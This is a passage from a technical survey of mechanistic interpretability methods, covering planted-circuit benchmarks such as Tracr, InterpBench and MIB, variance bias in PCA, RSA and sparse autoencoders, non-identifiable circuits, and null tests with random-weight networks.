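### Robot programs with the commands swapped

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) control more directly for what a probe learns by itself. They trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text contained the starting grid, the final grid and a program of six to ten commands, such as "move" and "turn left", but not the grids in between. They then probed the transformer after each command for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

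The transformer might store only the list of commands, with the probe computing where the robot is. To test this, Jin and Rinard relabelled the intermediate states as if the commands had different meanings, with "turn right" making the robot turn left, "turn left" making it move, and "move" making it turn right. If the transformer stored only the commands, the probe would predict both sets of labels equally well. Higher accuracy on the real labels must therefore come from something the transformer learned.

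Let $\mathrm{acc}(A, B)$ be the accuracy when the transformer trains on world $A$ and the probe on world $B$. The transformer's contribution is $\mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M', M)$, where $M$ is the real world and $M'$ the altered one. Measuring it directly would require training a second transformer on the altered world. But if the altered world is a fair comparison, then $\mathrm{acc}(M, M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M', M)$, so

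$$\mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M', M) \;\ge\; \mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M, M').$$

The right-hand side requires only a second probe. It was positive for linear and non-linear probes alike by the end of training.

Raw accuracy was misleading. The largest probe was about 51 percent accurate for steps six to ten, where training programs could end, and this was 15 points better than on the altered labels. It was about 58 percent accurate for earlier and later steps, but only 7 points better than on the altered labels.

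The method requires a plausible alternative world, which is easy to construct for robot commands but hard for language. Jin and Rinard illustrate the difficulty by asking what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

### Sparse features in models of formal languages

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on two-layer transformers that had learned nested brackets, arithmetic expressions or a small fragment of English. More than 99 percent of the strings these transformers generated were valid, so they must have tracked the relevant structure in some way.

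The TopK autoencoders found features that matched the grammars. The English model had one for each part of speech. In the arithmetic model, where operators come before their operands, one feature was active exactly when one more expression would complete the string. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty consistently failed to find interpretable features.

Small changes in training had large effects. For English, Menon and colleagues replaced the hidden states with the TopK reconstructions and measured the percentage of strings that were still valid. It averaged 92 percent without normalisation and 0.4 percent when they normalised both the inputs and the reconstructions.

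Changing the features had almost no effect on the output. When Menon and colleagues fixed the adjective feature at values across its range, the mix of parts of speech in the generated text stayed the same. Fixing the arithmetic feature did not change how many expressions the model wrote. The model needs this count to write valid strings, so either the feature does not carry the count the model uses, or other features carry it too.

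They then added a term to the autoencoder's loss that rewards features with predictable effects on the output. After this change, raising the adjective feature produced more nouns, the only words that can follow adjectives in this grammar. However, the text became much less grammatical, and the method found such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. For these three, what can come next does not depend on the earlier context. The new term therefore favours features with simple effects, and the autoencoder may miss others that the model uses.

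### Writing an algorithm into the weights

With *Tracr* (2023), a researcher writes a program and a compiler turns it into transformer weights. A program that calculates what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets, for example, needs just one attention head. The head gives each of the $i$ tokens a weight of $1/i$, and its value is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \frac{1}{i}\, \mathbf{1}[\text{token } j \text{ is an opening bracket}].$$

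With a compiled transformer, the researcher knows the mechanism as well as the rules of the data. But compiled transformers are unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) write in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and that none of its features are in superposition. The *Tracr* paper acknowledges the lack of realism and says that compiling a fully featured language model will probably never be possible.

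### Training a transformer to follow an algorithm

Gupta and colleagues use compiled programs as templates for 85 more realistic transformers. They assign each step of a program to a part of a new transformer, such as an attention head, and train the transformer with interchange interventions. Swapping a value in the program and swapping the corresponding part of the transformer should have the same effect on the output.

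This is not enough, because parts without an assigned step may still influence the output. Suppose the program calculates $3x + 2$ and one part of the transformer holds $3x$. Two unassigned parts might hold $x$ and $-x$. They cancel out, so every swap of the assigned part gives the right result, but swapping only one of the unassigned parts changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap unassigned parts during training and penalise any change. The full loss is

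$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\ell\big(A_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\, T_{\pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)}_{\text{assigned parts}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\ell\big(y_b,\, T_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)}_{\text{unassigned parts}} + \underbrace{\ell\big(y_b,\, T(b)\big)}_{\text{no swap}}.$$

$A$ is the program and $T$ is the transformer. The base input $b$ has the correct answer $y_b$, and the arrows mark values that come from a source input $s$. $V$ is a variable of the program, $\pi(V)$ is the part of $T$ assigned to it, and $U$ is an unassigned part. The function $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

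The main 16 transformers passed both swap tests on all validation examples. Replacing unassigned parts with their average values had no effect, but setting them to zero did. Gupta and colleagues admit that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although setting parts to zero is generally an unreliable test.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that perform a task. Gupta and colleagues scored five methods by how well they ranked connections inside the known circuit above those outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best overall. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points between two inputs, came second, and ACDC's lead over it was not statistically significant. Subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off, was a close third when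 applied to connections. Subnetwork probing applied to whole components and attribution patching with a single gradient both did clearly worse.

An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. The planted circuits thus made the test more sensitive. But the planted transformers had unusually small gradients, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they performed perfectly, so the gradient-based methods may have scored poorly for a reason that would not apply to natural models.

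### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods mainly on four natural models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Since nobody knows these models' circuits, they measure how much of a model's behaviour a proposed circuit $C$ preserves:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to an altered input, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Everything outside the circuit takes its values from the altered input. One of the scores is the average distance between $f(C)$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes.

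They also trained one small transformer to follow a known circuit. Its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The table compares results on this transformer with those on two natural models for the same task.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
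| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Patching each connection is the best method on GPT-2, but on the known circuit it does worse than random scores. Information flow routes, which compare vectors without any intervention, do about as well as most other methods on the known circuit but are close to random on Qwen. Part of the mismatch may come from the measures, since a method can preserve a model's behaviour without finding the connections the model normally uses. Mueller and colleagues also ran the patching method on fewer examples because it is slow. With only one planted model, we cannot tell how typical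 the ranking of methods on it is.

The other half of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search was the best method overall. For answer position in Llama, its interchange intervention accuracy averaged 77 percent across layers, compared with 66 percent for selecting ordinary neurons and 58 percent for selecting sparse autoencoder features.

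These scores also depend on whether the models actually use the proposed algorithm. Results for the carried one in two-digit addition were at chance in Gemma-2 and only slightly better in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may encode it non-linearly. Because the models' true algorithm is unknown, the benchmark cannot distinguish these possibilities from a failure of the methods.

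A competition in late 2025 raised several scores. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that combining several circuit methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. No circuit method was best on every measure, and the results include no scores for the new methods on the known circuit. New variants of alignment search with non-linear training reached 70 percent at locating a city's country in Llama, up from 58 percent for the original. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables the model does not have, and ask for more controls.

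### Requirements for a proposed mechanism

Even without an answer key, researchers can state in advance what a correct explanation must satisfy and then test each requirement. This axiomatic approach divides both the network and the proposed algorithm into steps. Let $f_k$ be the network's step $k$, which turns hidden state $h_{k-1}$ into $h_k$, and let $g_k$ be the algorithm's step. The function $\tau_k$ translates hidden states into the algorithm's values, and $\rho_k$ translates values back into hidden states. A strict set of requirements would be that, for nearly all inputs:

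1. The steps match: $\tau_k(f_k(h_{k-1})) = g_k(\tau_{k-1}(h_{k-1}))$.
2. The algorithm's step can replace the network's: using $\rho_k(g_k(\tau_{k-1}(h_{k-1})))$ instead of $h_k$ leaves the output unchanged.
3. Swapping parts of the network that the explanation leaves out does not change the output.

Suppose the proposed algorithm finds the subject's number and then chooses the verb. A model could meet the first requirement by encoding number in a decodable form, even if it never used that encoding. To test the second, a researcher would replace the hidden state at "cabinet" with a standard state for "plural subject". If the model relied on the word "keys" itself, the replacement would remove information about that word and could change the output. *Tracr* suggests a similar test, replacing parts of a trained model with compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues added the third requirement to their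 training.

Small errors can add up. If each of ten steps matches on 99 percent of inputs, the whole explanation could still fail on as many as 10 percent.

The requirements also don't guarantee a useful explanation. A network is a perfect explanation of itself, so the algorithm has to be simpler than the network. And if the translations can be arbitrarily complex, they can perform the algorithm's computation themselves, as Sutter and colleagues proved for alignment maps. Gupta and colleagues argue that any procedure for checking circuits must itself be tested on whether it can distinguish true circuits from false ones. Models with known circuits make such tests possible.

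### Do the results carry over to natural models?

The main objection to planted mechanisms is that they are cleaner than learned ones. Each transformer in InterpBench is tiny and performs one task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Success on InterpBench may therefore not carry over to Llama, just as success on brackets did not carry over to English in the tests of word interactions.

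Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that cannot find the circuit in such a simple model will not give faithful results on a large one. This is a good argument when the planted case is easier in every relevant way, but it isn't always. For example, small gradients in a planted model make gradient-based methods less accurate, and a natural model may not have this problem. Before rejecting a method, researchers should check whether something peculiar to the planted model caused the failure.

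More realistic tests would make successes and failures more informative. Gupta and colleagues suggest training each transformer to perform many algorithms at once, and SynthSAEBench adds correlations and hierarchies to artificial features. Jumelet and Zuidema propose making the training data gradually more complex, which could show how complex the data can become before a method stops working.

Planted models are especially useful for checking whether a method finds things that are not there. McCoy and colleagues tested their method this way, on networks built with and without shared word vectors. To run a similar test for the carried 1, researchers could train one transformer to add by carrying and another to add by a different algorithm, then apply the non-linear methods from the competition to both. If a method found a carried 1 in both transformers, finding it in Llama would be little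 evidence that Llama adds by carrying.

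## What analysis of representations can miss

Models with planted mechanisms can reveal when a method finds something that is not there. It is harder to notice when a method misses something the model does use. Many methods are prone to this error because they start from whatever varies most in the hidden states across inputs. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, question the assumption behind this practice, that signals explaining more of the variance matter more to the computation.

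### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to compute two features at once from lists of 32 binary inputs. The first was the value of a single input, which is a linear feature. The second was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is non-linear because the effect of each input depends on the other three. The trained network computed both correctly on all held-out examples.

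They then examined the last hidden layer, from which the network computes each answer with one linear step. For each feature, they measured reverse predictivity, the share of the variance in the hidden states that a linear regression on the feature's value explains. The easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent.

Both answers can still be equally accurate. If a feature is on half the time and moves the hidden state from $\bar h - m$ to $\bar h + m$, where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state, it contributes $\lVert m \rVert^2$ to the variance. Ten times the variance therefore means only $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the distance, and the output layer can make up for a shorter distance with larger weights. Lampinen and colleagues also confirmed that the network used both signals. Shifting the hidden state along the average difference between a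 feature's two values reversed the network's answer for that feature on every example. It left the other answer unchanged, except when they shifted the hard feature by an extreme amount. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a smaller shift than reversing the answer for the easy one.

### Why the easy feature explains more variance

Learning order explains part of the gap, because networks usually learn simple features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

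The other cause is that a network can represent a non-linear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. For example, XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute it from "at least one" and "both", or from "only the first" and "only the second".

| Inputs | XOR | Code 1: at least one, both | Code 2: only first, only second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
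| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

An output layer can compute XOR from either code, by subtracting the second number from the first in code 1 or adding them in code 2. But no function converts either code into the other, because each gives the same state to two inputs that the other distinguishes. In both codes, XOR explains only a third of the variance, although the network computes both numbers only to obtain XOR. The rest of the variance comes from differences between inputs with the same XOR value.

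Lampinen and colleagues counted this remainder by giving the regression a separate label for every combination of the inputs that the hard feature depends on. This alone left a large gap between the easy and hard features. The gap vanished when they also trained the model on the hard feature first, and sometimes the hard feature then explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

Features that were rarely present in the training data also explained less variance. In transformers trained to answer questions about artificial English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, perhaps because there are more nouns to choose from. A method that ranks signals by variance could therefore rank grammatical number too low, even though it determines the choice between "is" and "are". *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) proposes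 that the language of a text dominates the hidden states of multilingual models if it is easy to recognise and helps to predict the answer.

The bias can also favour the harder feature. In some image networks, an object's shape explained more of the variance in the representations than its colour did, although the networks learned shape more slowly. Correcting for the bias in a new model is therefore hard without knowing which feature it favours.

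### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on:

$$u_k = \arg\max_u \mathrm{Var}(u \cdot h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert u \rVert = 1,\; u \perp u_1, \dots, u_{k-1}.$$

Researchers often plot the first two principal components of a network's representations. For the network with two features, this plot shows two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, but doesn't show the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues removed all but the first two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into later components.

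The same problem can affect simplified versions of a model. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Friedman and others in which a transformer reduced to the leading components of its keys and queries worked on ordinary test data but failed on harder examples, possibly because the discarded components mattered only for those examples.

Rescaling every direction in the last hidden layer to equal variance would mostly amplify noise, because only two of those directions can affect the network's two outputs.

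### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare networks with each other or with brains. They present the same inputs to both systems, measure the distance between every pair of hidden states within each system, and correlate the two sets of distances. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) defines it as

$$\mathrm{RSA}(A, B) = \mathrm{Spearman}\Big(\lVert h^A_i - h^A_j \rVert,\; \lVert h^B_i - h^B_j \rVert\Big)_{i<j}.$$

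The score is 1 if both systems put the pairs of inputs in the same order, from most to least similar.

Features with high variance produce the largest distances, so they dominate the similarity score. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Two networks trained on the same hard features could even look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results with cosine distance.

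The two codes for XOR show how this can happen. Inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are at distance 0 in code 1 and $\sqrt 2$ in code 2, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) are at distance $\sqrt 2$ in code 1 and 0 in code 2. The other four pairs are at distance 1 in both. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is −1, the lowest possible, although both networks compute XOR. A third network that copies the first input has a correlation of 0 with each of them, so by this measure it is more similar to each XOR network than they are to each other.

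Even networks that compute a linear function can differ in this way. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse networks with two linear layers, $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1\, x,$$

so the output stays the same while the hidden states change from $h$ to $Qh$. Their distances generally change too, unless $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues arranged a network's hidden states in the shape of an elephant without changing its output on the training data. They did much the same with a non-linear network that recognises handwritten digits, which kept all its predicted labels on the training set.

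They also identify conditions under which RSA is informative. The training data fully determine the distances between hidden states if a linear network solves the task with the smallest possible weights or is as robust as possible to noise in its weights. Good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not guarantee that the data determine these distances.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a reason to expect more agreement between trained networks. Suppose two networks have no redundant units and the task is hard enough to require many non-linear units. If their last layers match up to a linear map, then for almost all settings of the weights their earlier layers also match, down to individual units. The XOR networks do not refute this, because such a small task allows many solutions. In transformers, though, the residual stream matches only up to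 a linear map.

Yamins and Nayebi accept that ordinary RSA can still fail, because duplicating some units changes the distances but not the function. They describe corrections, but the main uncertainty is whether trained networks are close enough to minimal for the theory to apply. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that RSA and related measures were never intended to show that two systems share a mechanism.

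### Methods trained on reconstruction

An autoencoder that omitted the hard feature would lose about 5 percent of the variance, while omitting the easy one would cost it more than half. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect sparse autoencoders to favour features with high variance. The sparsity penalty can remove weak features entirely. For a feature of strength $a$ at right angles to all others, the best reconstructed strength is

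$$z = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\,\big[(a - z)^2 + \lambda z\big] = \max\big(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big).$$

The decomposition omits any feature that never exceeds $\lambda/2$, however much that feature affects the output. An autoencoder that explains 85 percent of the variance could be missing three features as large as the hard one. Natural language autoencoders also minimise squared error, so their training likewise favours descriptions that cover what varies most.

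High explained variance is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has captured what a model learned. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that sparse autoencoders explained about the same share of the variance in a trained Pythia-70m as in an untrained copy.

A supervised probe can detect a low-variance feature if researchers have thought to label it and the training data separate it from easier features. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states to predict a label that an easy feature and a harder one predicted equally well. The classifiers relied more on the easy feature, especially when both were highly predictive.

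### Computing on encrypted content

The hard feature explained little variance, but a linear layer could still read it. Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can compute with information that nobody can read from its internal states without a key. In a simple scheme that van Dijk and others published in 2010, a secret odd number $p$ hides a bit $m$:

$$c = pq + 2r + m.$$

Here $q$ is a large random number and $r$ a small one. Anyone who knows $p$ can recover $m$ by dividing $c$ by $p$ and checking whether the remainder is odd. Suppose $p = 101$. Then $714 = 101 \times 7 + 2 \times 3 + 1$ encrypts a 1, and $414 = 101 \times 4 + 2 \times 5 + 0$ encrypts a 0.

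Adding the two numbers gives 1,128, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by $p$. The remainder is odd, so the sum encrypts 1, the XOR of the two bits. Multiplying them gives 295,596, which leaves a remainder of 70. That is even, so the product encrypts 0, the AND of the two bits. XOR, AND and the constant 1 are enough to build any logical function, so a computer can run a whole program on encrypted data without knowing $p$, as long as the remainders stay small enough.

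Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system need not store the features it uses in any straightforward format. Similarly, a system's compositional structure can be hard to detect. An encrypted program could combine words and roles by a strict rule, but an observer would see this structure only after applying the right, highly non-linear decoding. If any decoding is allowed, though, the observer could also find structure in a code that gives every sentence an unrelated vector. So it is unclear when analyzing representations could settle whether a system's computations are compositional.

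Trained language models are unlikely to be as opaque as a system that computes on encrypted data. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which suggests that efficiency pushes learning systems toward simpler formats. A language model also has to produce readable text, so if it encrypted its hidden states, it would have to decrypt them before the output. The key would then be somewhere in its weights, where researchers could in principle find it. McCoy and colleagues also moved words between roles in GPT-OSS-20B with simple linear edits, which should not work on encrypted states.

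Variance bias is a more realistic concern, though its size in large language models is unknown. The networks in these experiments were small, and their two features mattered equally by design. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Fel and others of an image network trained on ordinary photographs, where simpler features also tended to matter more to the network's decisions. Variance may therefore be a better guide to importance in models trained on natural data, although complex features still influenced that network's decisions.

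### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Analysis can also produce several explanations that pass the chosen tests, in which case none of them is identifiable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer on every validation example with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

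They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Both algorithms had mappings to neurons that passed every interchange intervention, 159 in total. The non-linear representation dilemma is the extreme case, in which every algorithm for the task fits the network.

Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but preferring the simplest did not narrow them to one.

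*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how redundancy causes the problem. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Two attention heads might carry the subject's number to "cabinet" in this way. A circuit with only $A$ and a circuit with only $B$ both reproduce the output perfectly. They are equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to prefer either. But if a researcher sets $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the output correctly under all such interventions. More varied interventions can remove the ambiguity, although in a large model nobody knows in advance which ones are necessary.

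Language models have many interchangeable circuits too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence of tokens, using tokens of different frequencies. Repeated searches at the same frequency gave circuits that shared, on average, only 39 to 80 percent of their combined connections, depending on the model. Circuits for different frequencies overlapped slightly less, which could suggest specialised mechanisms.

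But connections found for only one frequency helped 81 to 97 percent as much at other frequencies as at their own. Swapping hidden states between frequencies also showed no difference in mechanism, and a smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results for the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search selects somewhat arbitrarily among circuits that perform the same computation. Non-uniqueness is therefore less alarming, because different circuits need not imply incompatible mechanisms, but no single circuit should count as *the* mechanism.

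Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that having several explanations is harmless if each one helps to predict and control the model. This holds only if the explanations agree wherever someone will rely on them. For example, a person who believed that only $A$ mattered would remove $A$ to stop the behaviour, but the behaviour would continue. Méloux and colleagues also argue that anyone who thinks the problem may disappear in larger networks has to show why. *Position* (2026) asks researchers at least to state the assumptions behind a causal claim, such as the assumption that the components they tested account for all causal pathways.

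### Statistical null tests

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing interpretability findings against networks in which there is nothing to find. Let $T$ be a result on the trained model, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ the results of the same analysis on $B$ copies with random weights. The p-value is

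$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, just enough for the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to linear probes, using 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes can also read parts of speech from untrained networks, and only the middle layers passed the test for parts of speech.

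In Pythia-160m, a probe on the word vectors of place names explained about 45 percent of the variance in their coordinates. Passing the vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. Probes on the final trained layers did significantly better, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its word vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues apply the same idea to the method instead of the model, with partly random autoencoders. But passing a null test does not make an explanation unique, since a circuit with only $A$ and a circuit with only $B$ could both outperform every random network.

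### When a pattern counts as a representation

Lampinen and colleagues use a pragmatic criterion, which they trace partly to the philosopher Rosa Cao. A pattern of activity counts as a representation of a property if the property can be reliably decoded from the pattern and changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Both the easy and the hard feature meet this criterion, however much of the variance each explains.

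The criterion is a sensible way to test a proposed representation, but it cannot show that the list of proposals is complete. Researchers usually find candidates with PCA, regression or clustering, so variance bias affects which ones they test. A strong intervention can also mask other influences and make one of several mechanisms look like the only one. Whether a state is decodable also depends on the observer. An encrypted state would meet the criterion for someone with the key and fail it for everyone else, although the system computes the same thing in both cases.

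Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking whether the known representations account for all of it. In their network, someone who knew only about the easy feature would notice that changing it never affects the second output. Nobody can list everything a language model does, but a researcher can run a similar check on subject-verb agreement. After finding a direction for the subject's number, the researcher could keep the component along that direction in the last hidden state of "The keys to the cabinet" and replace the rest with the values from "The key to the cabinet". If the model then gives "is" a higher probability than "are", it also uses information about number that lies outside the direction.
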